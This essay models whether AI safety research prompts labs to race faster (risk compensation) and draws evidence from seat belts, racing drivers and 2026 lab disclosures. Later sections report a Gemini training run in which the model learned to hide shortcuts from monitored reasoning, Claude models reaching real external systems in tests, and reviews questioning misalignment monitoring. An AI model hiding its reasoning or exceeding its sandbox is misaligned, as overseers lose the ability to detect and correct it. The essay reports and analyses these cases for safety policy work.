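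This explains why the labs in Gan's model slow down when weak safety research improves, but speed up when research improves beyond the baseline. At the baseline, the value of a month is already close to its peak at the speed the labs have chosen, so further progress lowers it. A 10 percent rise in productivity lowers it by 2 percent at that speed, and by 33 percent at the much slower pace set by a common rule, where the value is well past its peak.

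Fudenberg and Koh's model has two kinds of safety progress. One makes waiting more useful, which leads labs to hold back, and the other makes going ahead less dangerous, which leads them to speed up. In Gan's model, a single research programme makes waiting more useful and going ahead less dangerous.

### Requiring labs to do more safety work

A government could also require every lab to put more of its computing power into safety. Gan's labs respond to this by racing faster, at the expense of the computing power they use to serve customers:

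| Safety share of computing power | Capability research share | Risk if that share had stayed at 50% | Risk after labs respond | Risk under a common rule | Offset ratio when racing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 50% | 75% | 75% | 5.8% | – |
| 10% | 59% | 65% | 67.5% | 5.0% | 0.25 |
| 25% | 75% | 46% | 53.6% | 4.1% | 0.26 |

The third column and the offset ratios come from putting the higher safety shares into the paper's formulas, and do not appear in the paper itself. In the last row, labs use all their remaining computing power for capability research and serve no customers, so they can't go any faster. This limits the offset.

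Even without an offset, five times as much safety computing makes safety research only 1.6 times as fast in Gan's model. Gan assumes that half of the baseline learning needs no dedicated computing power and that the other half has diminishing returns.

Among racing labs, raising the safety share from 5 to 25 percent cuts the risk from 75 to 53.6 percent, while a common pace at the same safety share would cut it to 4.1 percent. Much of this difference comes from a very long delay. If a common rule may add no more than 12 months, the lowest risk possible with the original 5 percent safety share is 47 percent, which is still below the 53.6 percent for racing labs with a 25 percent share.

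One lab slowing down alone would reduce the risk much less than the common rule would. If one lab slows to the rule's pace, its two rivals cut their research share from 50 to 35 percent, and the risk falls to 57 percent. That drop is 27 percent of the reduction under the common rule. A pledge by all three to slow down wouldn't last without enforcement, because each lab would gain by breaking it.

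The number of labs also matters. With two labs, the hurdle falls to 5.0 percent and the risk to 53 percent. With four, the hurdle rises to 10.6 percent, the labs race as fast as the model allows, and the risk is 81 percent. These figures isolate the effect of competition because they assume that an extra lab doesn't add to the industry's total hazard at a given pace.

Labs would also slow to the pace set by the common rule if they all published their capability findings immediately. No lab could get ahead of the others, and each lab's research would speed up the whole industry, so each lab would take the whole hazard into account. Gan treats this as an ideal case. In practice, labs publish late and keep some research private, and what they publish also reaches foreign rivals, which the model omits.

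### How far the numbers can be trusted

Gan's main inputs are scenario assumptions. The 75 percent risk, the 18-month development period and the three companies all come from the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, which gives these figures "for the sake of example" and says its authors are highly uncertain about the speed of AI development and the difficulty of alignment. Gan uses the same example's 40 percent risk under a regime that caps each company's risk to work out how productive safety research is, then sets the effect of an early arrival to match the assumed 50 percent research share.

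The results change a good deal when the full-speed risk is 25 percent:

| | 75% case | 25% case |
|---|---|---|
| Risk when labs race | 75% | 25% |
| Risk under a common rule | 5.8% | 3.8% |
| Racing hurdle | 8.3% a month | 1.7% a month |
| Racing hurdle as a multiple of the common rule's | 33 | 6.9 |

In the 25 percent case, a common rule still removes most of the risk, but competition for the prize matters less. If the prize didn't depend on speed, the labs would put 5.2 percent of their computing power into capability research, compared with 0.33 percent in the 75 percent case. The experiments with more productive safety research and higher safety shares use only the 75 percent case, so their offset ratios may not apply to the 25 percent case.

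The model can't be fitted with a positive effect of early arrival if the full-speed risk is below about 12 percent, because discounting and the uncounted hazard alone then push labs past the assumed research share. Median estimates in surveys of AI researchers are 5 to 10 percent, although the surveys didn't cover a full-speed race. The fit also fails if full-speed development takes less than about 13 months. With the baseline value of early arrival, labs in a 9- or 12-month race put 95 percent of their computing power into capability research, which is the model's limit, so they can't respond to a safety gain by going faster.

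## Measuring how much of a safety gain is offset

The models allow offset ratios from below 0 to well above 1, so the usual size of the effect has to be measured. Most of the evidence comes from driving, where deaths are common enough to count and governments have required new safety devices for decades.

To calculate an offset ratio, researchers need to know what the risk would have been if people had not changed their behavior. Nobody can observe this, and much of the disagreement between researchers comes from how they estimate it.

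### Peltzman's study and its critics

American safety rules of the 1960s required new cars to have seat belts, dual brakes, a padded instrument panel, a stronger windscreen and a steering column that absorbs energy in a crash. Engineering studies implied that annual highway deaths would have been 20 percent higher without them. Peltzman used economic and other trends to estimate what the death rate would have been without the rules, then compared that estimate with the actual rate. He found no benefit, because fewer people died inside cars but more pedestrians and motorcyclists died. There were also more non-fatal accidents.

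Peltzman (1975), in *Regulation of Automobile Safety*, argued that safety rules had made accidents less harmful to drivers, who responded by taking more risks. Pedestrian deaths matter most to this argument because seat belts can't protect pedestrians. If more pedestrians die after belts are introduced, a change in driving is a plausible cause.

Critics attacked Peltzman's estimate of what would have happened without the car safety rules. *Critique of Sam Peltzman's Study* reconstructed his equations and found them too unstable to predict anything. It also argued that he had chosen some variables arbitrarily and left out important factors. Robertson (1977), in *A critical analysis of Peltzman's "The effects of automobile safety regulation"*, changed the model to account for cars and motorcycles separately, dropped measures that he thought distorted it, and found that regulation had reduced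 deaths. Garbacz (1985), in *A Note On Peltzman's Theory Of Offsetting Consumer Behavior*, re-estimated the basic model with richer data and found little or no offset.

Decades later, in *Sam Peltzman Thinks You Should Belt Up*, Peltzman called the study "a primitive piece of work" and said he would ask an undergraduate who handed it in to redo it. He still defends the basic idea and says his critics accept it too, disagreeing only about the size of the response in particular cases.

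### Seat belts, airbags and brakes

Later researchers could better estimate what would have happened without a safety rule, because wearing a seat belt became compulsory at different times in different American states. New York passed the first such law in December 1984, and by 1997 every other state except New Hampshire had followed. *The Effects of Mandatory Seat Belt Laws on Driving Behavior*, by Cohen and Einav, compared states that had passed a law with those that had not yet passed one.

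Cohen and Einav also had to account for drivers being more likely to buckle up when the roads are dangerous, which can make belts look as if they cause deaths. They think this misled some earlier researchers into finding an offset. To avoid this problem, they looked only at changes in belt use caused by the laws. Laws raised belt use by about 22 percentage points where the police could stop people for not wearing a belt, and by 11 points where the police could fine them only after stopping them for something else.

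With this correction, higher belt use clearly reduced deaths inside cars and had no statistically significant effect on deaths among pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists. Cohen and Einav estimated that raising belt use from 68 to 90 percent would save 1,500 to 3,000 lives a year, compared with the government's estimate of 5,536. If the government's figure for the direct effect was right, the offset ratio would be between 0.46 and 0.73. But more careless driving should also have killed more people outside cars, and the data show no clear sign of that. The official estimate may have been too high, and a safety measure can fall short of such a forecast even if nobody's behaviour changes.

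In *Mandatory Seatbelt Laws and Traffic Fatalities*, Anderson, Liang and Sabia (2022) extended the analysis to 2019 and found that the stricter kind of law reduced deaths inside cars by 5 to 9 percent. Most of their estimates show no effect on deaths outside cars. But when they gave populous states more weight, three of four estimates showed more deaths outside cars after a state tightened an existing law, which fits risk compensation.

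Anderson and colleagues also tracked the effect of the stricter laws over time. In one version of the analysis, deaths inside cars were 5 percent lower in the year a law took effect and 9 percent lower after four or more years. If drivers had gradually learned to take more risks, the benefit should have shrunk, unless belt use kept rising fast enough to hide the effect of the added risk.

The evidence on airbags is much weaker. *An Exploration of the Offset Hypothesis Using Disaggregate Data* (Winston, Maheshri and Mannering, 2006) studied 1,307 drivers in Washington State from 1992 to 1996, when buyers could still choose whether to have airbags or anti-lock brakes, which prevent skidding. Neither device had a statistically significant effect on collisions or injuries. The researchers concluded that drivers had traded the extra safety for faster trips.

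Their numbers are too imprecise to show this. They estimated that airbags cut the probability of an evident injury by 20 percent, with a standard error of 25 percent, so the true effect could range from a large reduction to a moderate increase. Their original sample contained only 16 accidents with an evident injury or worse. The direct effect is also unclear, because the paper gives the engineering forecast as a 20 percent cut in injuries in one place and a cut of up to 40 percent in evident injuries or worse in another. The offset ratio is 0 with the lower forecast and 0.5 with the higher one.

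Safety-conscious drivers were more likely to have airbags, and they have fewer serious accidents in any car. A simple comparison of cars with and without airbags would therefore overstate how many injuries airbags prevent, which could hide an offset from riskier driving.

Anti-lock brakes provide more direct evidence of changed behaviour. Winston and colleagues cite a finding that taxi drivers with these brakes followed other vehicles more closely. In a Munich taxi fleet, cabs with anti-lock brakes crashed slightly more often over three years than otherwise identical cabs without them.

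Drivers can also respond to greater safety by paying less attention. *The Peltzman Hypothesis Revisited*, an analysis of individual accident reports, linked safer conditions to more inattentive and more aggressive driving. An AI developer that chooses a higher capability level is like an aggressive driver, and one that cuts its own safety effort is like an inattentive driver. Someone who tracked only release dates would miss the cut in safety effort.

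### Racing drivers

Motor racing avoids some of the difficulties of studying drivers on ordinary roads. Russell Sobel told Insurance Journal's *Auto Safety Backfires at NASCAR, Says Professor* (2007) that data from NASCAR, the American stock car series, let researchers observe the same drivers on the same tracks in the same weather as their cars became safer. In *Automobile Safety Regulation and the Incentive to Drive Recklessly* (2007), Sobel and Nesbit analysed races from 1972 to 1993 and found that making cars 10 percent safer led to about 2 percent more reckless driving, according to Building Speed's *NASCAR Drivers’ Risky Behavior and the Peltzman Effect* (2015). Accidents rose, but injuries still fell.

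Andrew Maness found a somewhat larger response in 662 races from 1994 to 2013. Sex, Drugs and Economics (2014), an economics blog, reports his estimate that a 10 percent improvement in driver safety raised recklessness by as much as 3.8 percent.

Econlib's *What the Peltzman Effect Is and Isn't* quotes a finding from Pope and Tollison's *Rubbin' Is Racin'* (2010) that compulsory head-and-neck restraints almost eliminated serious injuries to drivers but increased the number of accidents per race. The extra accidents put spectators and pit crews, whom the restraints did not protect, at greater risk. An average over everyone at the track could hide the added risk to these two groups.

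Formula One is the clearest case of a full offset. Potter estimated in *Estimating the Offsetting Effects of Driver Behavior in Response to Safety Regulation* that safety changes between 1963 and 1973 left the number of driver casualties unchanged on average.

The racing results become offset ratios with a simple assumption. Suppose a 10 percent safer car cuts the chance of injury in a crash by 10 percent, and 2 percent more reckless driving causes 2 percent more crashes. Injuries then fall by 8.2 percent instead of 10 percent, which is a ratio of 0.18. On this basis, the studies compare as follows:

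| Study | Safety measure | Offset ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Peltzman | US car safety rules | About 1 |
| Garbacz | The same rules | About 0 |
| Anderson and colleagues | Stricter seat belt laws | No clear offset |
| Winston and colleagues | Airbags | 0 or 0.5, very uncertain |
| Sobel and Nesbit | Safer NASCAR cars | About 0.2 |
| Maness | Safer NASCAR cars | Up to about 0.3 |
| Potter | Safer Formula One cars | About 1 |

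None of these studies shows a clear backfire in total deaths or injuries. The NASCAR ratios are close to those in Gan's model of three AI labs, but this doesn't confirm the model, because NASCAR racing and AI development have little in common beyond competition.

### A medical trial

Risk compensation is easier to measure in medicine than on roads or racetracks, because researchers can randomly assign who gets the protection. In a South African trial published in 2005, doctors offered circumcision to a random half of the men immediately and to the rest later, to test whether it protected them from HIV. The circumcised men had slightly more sexual contact during the trial but 60 percent fewer new infections. Adjusting for differences in behaviour raised the estimated protection to 61 percent, so the behavioural response cancelled only about one-sixtieth of the benefit.

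The men in the trial did not yet know that circumcision worked. Men who learned of the result later had less reason to be careful, so the trial may understate the long-run change in behavior. Placebo-controlled trials of pills have a bigger problem because neither group knows who has the real drug, so both feel equally protected and behave alike. Such a trial measures the drug's direct effect well but can't detect any risk compensation it causes. A laboratory test of an AI safeguard on a fixed model has the same limitation.

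### Why some offsets are larger than others

No study has varied the possible causes one at a time, so the reasons for these differences are partly guesswork. Competition is a likely reason, since taking a small extra risk can win a race but gains a commuter very little. Distance from the capability limit probably matters too, since many people on ordinary roads already drive about as fast as they want to or as traffic allows, so extra protection changes little.

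People can respond only to safety they notice. A driver can feel anti-lock brakes working but is unlikely to think about an energy-absorbing steering column. The economist David Henderson writes in Econlib that he slowed from about 65–70 to 55 miles per hour when his daughter took off her seat belt to fetch a book, an obvious change in her safety.

Responses can also fade or grow as people adapt. When Sweden switched from driving on the left to the right in 1967, car insurance claims fell by 40 percent, according to Building Speed. Claims returned to their old level after about six weeks, and deaths after two years. This is risk compensation in reverse, because the switch made the roads seem more dangerous. It suggests that a short study could mistake a temporary response for a permanent one.

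AI developers resemble racing drivers more than commuters in two of these respects. They compete closely, and they test their own safety measures, so they are unlikely to overlook an improvement. But they take much longer than drivers to respond to it.

### An experiment with an AI race

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* tested directly whether people in a race take more risks when the danger is lower. The researchers recruited 471 people online and analysed the choices of 338, most of whom had completed the whole experiment. Each participant played a technology company racing against one other person.

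In every round, both players chose between safe development, which moved them forward by 1 step, and unsafe development, which moved them 1.5 steps and paid more at once. The race lasted at least five rounds, and each round from the fifth onwards had a 20 percent chance of being the last. The winner received a prize worth £2 but could then suffer a setback that wiped out all earnings from the race. The probability of a setback was a maximum risk multiplied by the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen unsafe development. The researchers set this maximum at 90, 60 or 10 percent for different groups:

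| Maximum risk | Participants | Unsafe choices | Setback risk for a winner who made the average share of unsafe choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 136 | 56.4% | 51% |
| 60% | 105 | 55.8% | 33% |
| 10% | 97 | 64.0% | 6% |

The last column is the product of the two percentages before it. Cutting the maximum risk from 90 to 60 percent had almost no effect on behaviour, so the offset ratio was about zero. Allowing for chance, the ratio was probably between −0.2 and 0.2, or in a somewhat wider range because players in a pair influenced each other. The researchers registered this comparison before collecting data.

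This result is surprising because the safety gain should have backfired badly, as it did for the cautious states in the model by Stafford and colleagues. The paper also works out the best strategies for players who choose among four simple rules, such as always playing safe or copying the rival's last move. Such players would always choose safe development at a maximum risk of 90 percent, but always choose unsafe development at 60 percent. Real participants did not behave this way. They may not have worked out the best strategy in a game that took only a few minutes, whereas a company with years of experience and large sums at stake might do so.

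At a maximum risk of 10 percent, participants did choose unsafe development more often, by about 8 percentage points. The evidence that the lower risk caused this is weak. The researchers added this group after seeing the first results, and 69 percent of its members were South African, compared with 23 percent in the group with a maximum risk of 60 percent and 43 percent in the group with a maximum risk of 90 percent. The difference is just statistically significant in a simple comparison of averages, but not in an analysis that controls for nationality, sex, age and attitude to risk. One caption in the paper reverses the direction of the difference, but the averages are clear.

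Even taken at face value, the increase offsets only about 3 percent of the safety gain from cutting the maximum risk from 60 to 10 percent. The design could not have produced a large offset, because it limited how much risk participants could take. If every participant had switched to unsafe development in every round, the offset would still have been only 16 percent. A developer that can keep building stronger systems can keep adding risk until it reaches its capability limit.

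Rivals' behaviour predicted choices better than the level of risk did. A participant's odds of choosing unsafe development were about 2.4 times as high if the rival had chosen it in the previous round, holding the participant's own last choice and position in the race constant. The effect of falling behind, which gave the paper its title, is less certain. When both players had just played safe, each step a participant was ahead lowered their odds of an unsafe choice by about a quarter, but this was statistically significant in only one of two versions of the full analysis. When the participant had just made an unsafe choice, the estimates instead suggested that being further ahead raised those odds.

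The researchers had not planned these analyses in advance, and they warn that the results show associations rather than causes. The setback hurt only the player who had taken the risk, so the experiment can't show how people act when they risk a catastrophe that would also harm their rivals and everyone else.

### How to measure an offset by AI developers

There appears to be no direct estimate of the offset ratio for AI developers. One would need records for each developer from before and after a safety method spreads:

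- when it released each model, and to how many users
- how capable each model was at release
- how long it tested each model between the end of training and release
- how much staff time and computing power it spent on its own safety work

The first three items would show whether the developer had raised its capability level or become less careful about testing. The last would reveal crowding out, which can happen without any change in release dates.

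Records from one developer can't separate the effect of the safety method from everything else that changed at the same time. The seat belt studies suggest a solution, which is to compare developers that adopt the method early with those that adopt it later. Suppose tests on fixed models show that a method halves serious incidents. In an invented example, developers that adopt it go from 10 incidents a year to 9, while incidents at the others rise from 10 to 12 because all models are becoming more capable. The offset ratio then depends on the comparison:

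| Comparison | Incidents without the method | Incidents with the method and unchanged behaviour | Actual incidents | Offset ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adopters before and after | 10 | 5 | 9 | 0.8 |
| Adopters and other developers | 12 | 6 | 9 | 0.5 |
| The same, if rivals' reactions added 1 incident | 11 | 5.5 | 9 | 0.64 |

The simple before-and-after comparison exaggerates the offset because it counts general progress in AI as an effect of the safety method. Comparing adopters with other developers fixes this only if the method doesn't affect those other developers, and in a race it probably would. If adopters speed up, their rivals may speed up too, as the experiment's participants seemed to do, and the comparison then misses part of the response. The last row corrects for this, but a researcher would have to estimate the correction.

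Developers also choose which methods to adopt and when. Careful developers may adopt a method first, as safety-conscious drivers did with airbags, and the offset would then look too small. A developer may also adopt a method because it is about to release a more dangerous model, just as drivers buckle up on dangerous roads. The method would then seem to have caused the risk it was meant to reduce. To avoid both errors, researchers need cases where adoption depends on something unrelated to a developer's caution or plans. They might use a law that takes effect in one country first, or a method that happens to work with only some developers' systems.

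The pedestrian test has an equivalent in AI. A filter that stops people from using a model to design weapons doesn't prevent the model from deleting a customer's files by mistake. If such accidents rise among developers that adopt the filter, but not among others, the filter may have encouraged those developers to release stronger models or do less testing. This test doesn't require knowing how well the filter works, but it shows only that behaviour changed and can't give the offset ratio by itself.

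Because developers respond with a lag, a study that ends early can find no offset even if the eventual ratio is above 1. A longer study covers more new models, safety methods and regulations that could also explain the results. The seat belt researchers could account for such changes because they had data from 50 states over several decades, but there are only a few frontier AI developers, and each releases only a few major models a year.

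Researchers can't use catastrophes as data, so they have to use lesser incidents, near misses or test results. These may not change in the same way as the risk of catastrophe. A developer could reduce everyday failures while increasing the risk of a rare disaster, and researchers who relied on its incident count would then estimate a small offset when the true one was large.

Experiments are easier with users than with developers. A researcher could tell a random half of an AI assistant's users that it has a new safeguard, then count how many planted errors each half catches. This would measure how much less carefully users check the assistant's output when they feel protected, but not how developers respond.

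A funder can get better evidence by asking developers, before a safety method spreads, to record when they expect to release their next models, how long they will test them and what results would make them delay. If a developer then releases a stronger model sooner or tests it for less time, the funder can compare this with the original plan instead of guessing what the developer would have done without the method.

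## Checking whether AI developers are holding back and judge safety correctly

Even without a measured offset ratio, a funder can narrow the range of likely values by checking how much restraint developers have and whether they judge safety gains accurately. Restraint matters because a developer can respond to a safety gain only by giving some up. Its judgment matters because it responds to the gain it believes it has made.

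### How restraint limits the offset

Suppose the hazard is C/S and a safety measure multiplies S by m. A developer that operates at a fraction f of its capability limit can at most go up to the limit, which multiplies C by 1/f. Putting this largest possible response into the definition of the offset ratio gives a ceiling:

offset ratio ≤ (1/f − 1) ÷ (m − 1)

The ceiling is an illustration, not a published result. It holds regardless of what the developer wants or how many rivals it has, as long as the hazard formula is correct and the measure doesn't change the capability limit.

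| Developer's position | Ceiling if the measure cuts the hazard by 20% | By 50% | By 75% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% of its limit | 0.44 | 0.11 | 0.04 |
| 75% of its limit | 1.33 | 0.33 | 0.11 |
| 50% of its limit | 4 | 1 | 0.33 |
| 25% of its limit | 12 | 3 | 1 |

If a measure halves the hazard, a developer already at 90 percent of its limit can cancel at most about a tenth of the benefit by giving up its remaining restraint. The measure could backfire only if the developer started below half its limit. A developer can cancel a larger share of a smaller safety gain, because giving up even a little restraint can outweigh it.

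Outsiders can't observe f directly, because only the developer knows what it would do if safety were no concern. A funder therefore has to infer the developer's restraint from its behavior.

### The objection that developers hardly hold back

In a reply to Trammell's analysis, one reader doubted that AI developers show any "meaningful restraint" and thought they were going nearly as fast as they could, and might continue until they succeeded or caused a catastrophe. If so, f is close to 1, the ceiling is close to 0, and safety work simply helps.

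Trammell largely agreed about the present, but thought there was a good chance restraint would grow along with AI's benefits and risks.

His answer matters even for work done today, because safety research remains available after conditions change. For the developer with k = 1 and a capability limit of 3, doubling S from 4 to 8 raises the chance of survival from 47 to 69 percent, because the limit keeps it at C = 3. If a new kind of system raised the limit to 20, the developer would still choose C = 3 at S = 4 but would choose C = 7 at S = 8, so the same research would lower its chance of survival from 47 to 42 percent.

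The reader accepted that such a future was realistic, but thought the greatest danger would come from whichever developer expected the least risk and pressed ahead. The reader therefore thought that research would help if it gave all developers a similar, accurate picture of the danger, and that much technical safety work already does this. Trammell welcomed the point and said that concern about risk compensation could be a reason for safety work to keep doing so.

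### What companies' policies reveal

Frontier developers have written policies on what they will do when a model becomes dangerous. Google's Frontier Safety Framework and Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy both use capability thresholds, which Google calls Critical Capability Levels. Generally, a model past a threshold needs stronger safeguards before release. A company with such a policy has announced in advance that better safeguards will let it release more capable models.

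This makes some offset likely but doesn't show how large it would be. If a company's models are all below its thresholds, the policy isn't restraining any of them. The offset also depends on the kind of danger. Bowman, Wagner and colleagues wrote in *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) that Anthropic's policy had so far come into force mainly because of high-stakes misuse by people. At that time, a better defence against misuse could lead directly to a release, while research on whether models have dangerous goals of their own had a weaker link to release decisions.

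A company also decides how strict its own policy is, which it can't do with a legal ceiling on risk. Anthropic's August 2026 *Risk Report* listed updated thresholds for automated AI research and for developing novel biological and chemical weapons. METR, a group that evaluates AI models, agreed that catastrophic risk from the models covered was low. But its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

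### What release decisions reveal

Anthropic's limited release of Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 is stronger evidence of restraint than a written policy, because the company kept a finished product from most of its customers. But in June it made a model of that class, Claude Fable 5, generally available. Anthropic explained that it had wanted to release the model safely "as soon as we could", even if this meant safeguards that were too broad.

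Fable 5's safeguards rely on classifiers, separate AI systems that look for dangerous requests. The classifiers pass questions about cyberattacks and most questions about biology and chemistry to a weaker model. On average, they do this in fewer than 5 percent of sessions. In the rest, Fable 5 performs essentially as well as Mythos 5, the version for a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers.

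In November, Anthropic again released one underlying model in two forms. Claude Fable 5.2 is generally available and has strong cyber and biology safeguards. Organisations in cybersecurity and biomedical research can apply for the other form, Mythos 5.2. Anthropic's product page *Claude Fable 5.2* says that without safeguards, people could misuse such a model for far-reaching cyberattacks or dangerous biological weapons.

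This is close to the comparison a researcher would want. The company, date and model are the same, but the public gets the version with safeguards and only approved users get the other. It is good evidence that safeguards lead to wider release, but it doesn't show that they raised total risk. The classifiers might prevent more harm than wider access adds, although they target only misuse by users.

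The safeguards have also changed. In June, biology questions that triggered a classifier went to Claude Opus 4.8, but for Fable 5.2 they go to Opus 5, a newer model. Anthropic had updated Fable 5's biology safeguards to block far fewer harmless requests. Such changes give users more capability without a new release.

Use can grow for reasons unrelated to safety. Fable 5.2 costs $8 per million input tokens (the pieces of text a model reads), compared with $10 for Fable 5.1. Lower prices attract customers, so a funder who attributed all the growth in use to better safeguards would overestimate the offset.

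Developers also limit access for reasons other than fear of harm. Anthropic expected very high demand for Fable 5 and planned to remove the model from subscription plans after two weeks unless the company had enough computing capacity to keep it there. Publicity is another possible motive, since calling a model too dangerous to sell also advertises it. *Behold Mythos!*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, describes months of headlines that teased the model's extraordinary abilities before its wider launch.

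Other companies restrict their models in similar ways. According to Axios, OpenAI gives unrestricted access to its cyber-capable models only to vetted security researchers, government partners and corporate partners. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) also describes a trusted access programme. Anthropic went further with Claude Opus 4.7 by trying to reduce the model's cyber abilities. ITPro reported that tests of new safeguards on that model could shape the later public release of Mythos.

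These restrictions limit who can use a model and for what. They don't show that any company slowed its research, because a company can keep a model from the public and still use it to build the next one. Anthropic's August risk report covers unreleased models, and Fudenberg and Koh note a gap between what companies deploy and what they have internally.

### What the calls for pacing reveal

The September 2026 calls for pacing were about the speed of development itself. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk voiced support after Amodei's essay. More than 1,300 computer scientists signed an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed for pacing.

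These calls to slow down fit the objection to Trammell better than the idea that developers were already holding back, since someone who asks an industry to slow down presumably thinks it is going too fast. A company can also support a common slowdown while continuing at full speed until its rivals agree, as models of racing would predict. Critics offered a less flattering explanation, warning that government intervention could mainly protect established companies and their profits.

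Amodei did commit Anthropic to taking one step alone, which is to give outside evaluators ongoing access similar to that of employees (quoted in Gyges, 2026, *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*). This access makes a slowdown easier to verify but doesn't itself slow development.

Two months later, Anthropic released Fable 5.2. It scored 41.3 percent on the Remote Labor Index, a test based on real freelance projects, compared with 17.9 percent for Fable 5.1. The release shows that rapid progress continued, but it is only weak evidence about the effect of the calls, because the company had probably begun work on the model before September.

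In 2026, then, AI developers were visibly restricting access to cyber and biology skills much more than they were slowing development. A better misuse safeguard could therefore produce a noticeable response within months, while a general advance in alignment would probably produce a smaller one at first. If companies agree to pace development, the danger will fall, but they will also have more restraint to give up, and later safety breakthroughs could create pressure to relax the agreement.

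### How overrating a safety gain enlarges the offset

A developer with plenty of restraint may respond too much, too little or not at all, depending on how it judges a safety measure. Trammell includes such errors by separating the true survival probability, exp(−C/S), from the one the developer perceives:

perceived survival = exp(−C/S^z)

If z is 1, the developer is right. If z is above 1, it overrates each improvement, because doubling S looks to it like more than a doubling. It applies the same rule as before to the safety it perceives, so it chooses

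C = S^z − k

and the true probability of survival is exp(−(S^z − k)/S).

Suppose k is 0.5 and a research programme raises S from 1 to 2. At S = 1 the developer judges the danger correctly for any z, chooses C = 0.5 and has a 61 percent chance of survival. If it didn't respond to the programme, its chance would rise to 78 percent. Its actual response depends on z:

| z | How many times safer the technology seems | Capability chosen | Survival the developer expects | Actual survival | Offset ratio |
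|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.4 | 0.91 | 52% | 63% | 0.8 |
| 1 | 2 | 1.5 | 47% | 47% | 1.8 |
| 1.5 | 2.8 | 2.33 | 44% | 31% | 2.7 |

The programme backfires even when the developer judges the safety gain accurately, because k is positive. Overrating the gain lowers survival by another 16 points. A developer that underrates the gain offsets only part of it and ends up slightly safer than before.

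A safety improvement can leave a developer that overrates it worse off by the developer's own standards. This can't happen to a lone developer that judges risk correctly. At z = 3, doubling S makes the technology seem eight times safer, so the developer moves to C = 7.5 and its true expected payoff falls from 0.61 to 0.19.

A developer may also believe in a safety gain that doesn't exist. If S stays at 1 but the developer thinks S has doubled, the developer chooses C = 1.5, and survival falls from 61 to 22 percent. The offset ratio is undefined because there was no direct benefit to offset. One of Trammell's readers compared such cases to greenwashing and argued that it is worth telling people when a project reduces risk much less than they think.

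### Evidence that safety can look better than it is

A training run at Google shows how a developer could overestimate a gain in safety. Many AI models reason in writing before they answer, and developers read this reasoning for signs of bad behaviour. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. Shortcuts that the model discussed openly fell by 61 percent, but the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 to 36.4 percent.

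If the hazard were proportional to the number of shortcuts, a 61 percent fall would make S appear to rise by a factor of about 2.6. The true improvement was smaller, because some shortcuts were still there but no longer visible. The penalty also made the reasoning less useful for detecting other problems. Google caught the error and gave it as an example of why it doesn't penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

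More than one company faces this risk. Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who follows AI, noted in *Anthropic Risk Report* that Anthropic had disclosed exposing its models' reasoning to grading pressure. The disclosure alone doesn't establish how much the models learned to hide.

METR's October review of Anthropic's August risk report raises a broader doubt about how developers judge safety. Anthropic had rated the risk from misalignment in high-stakes settings as low, up from very low in its February report. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed with this rating as their best guess, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave less credit to the safeguards and alignment training, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

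The reason a risk is rated low matters as much as the rating. If the hazard is low because S is high, a developer can raise C and stay fairly safe, but if it is low because C is low, the safety will disappear as models improve. A developer that mistakes limited capability for good safeguards is likely to raise C too far in its next model.

Jurkovic and her colleagues weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that the company had withheld from the public version also led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

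The review was fairly light and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but made no redactions. METR had raised similar doubts before. In its 2025 review of a pilot report, it warned that some of Anthropic's conclusions might be overconfident, and METR (2026) judged that the February report didn't adequately support its rating of very low risk from automated research.

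Anthropic may still have judged the danger correctly from weak evidence, and METR mostly agreed with its ratings. But weak evidence makes mistakes more likely, and commercial pressure gives companies a reason to underestimate the danger.

Anthropic, for example, searched about 141,000 records of test sessions for past accidents. In July, it disclosed that it had found three incidents in which Claude models gained access to real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. An evaluation partner had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet.

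That search missed a group of sessions that also had internet access. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), staff found them in August while preparing records for METR. The sessions contained a fourth incident, from January, which had gone uncounted for about seven months. Anthropic then screened roughly 481 million records, examined 9.2 million of them more closely and found no other case as severe.

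These examples show that a developer can misjudge its own safety, but not that the mistake led it to release a model sooner. To establish that, a researcher would need to know what the developer would have done with accurate information.

### Evaluations that reveal danger

By the same reasoning, evaluations are a form of safety work that may not lead developers to take more risks in response. An evaluation tests what a model can do or how it behaves. It doesn't change how dangerous the model is, but it can correct a developer that believes the model is safer than it is.

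If a developer with k = 1 and S = 2 thinks the technology is twice as safe as it is, it chooses C = 2S − k = 3 and has a 22 percent chance of survival. An accurate evaluation would lead it to choose C = 1 and raise its chance to 61 percent. If researchers instead doubled S without correcting the error, the developer would choose C = 7, and its chance would fall to 17 percent.

Evaluations can also bring good news, which leads developers to take more risk. Suppose another developer with k = 1 knows only that S is equally likely to be 2 or 6. Without an evaluation, it maximises its expected payoff at about C = 2.85. An evaluation that reveals the true value changes its choice as follows:

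| True safety level | Survival without an evaluation | Capability after the evaluation | Survival after the evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 24% | 1 | 61% |
| 6 | 62% | 5 | 43% |
| Average | 43% | – | 52% |

The evaluation lowers survival when S is 6, but raises it by much more when S is 2. The average gain of 9 points depends on these invented numbers, and the result could differ in other cases. Evaluations are most attractive to funders when developers are too optimistic, because accurate results will then usually make developers more careful.

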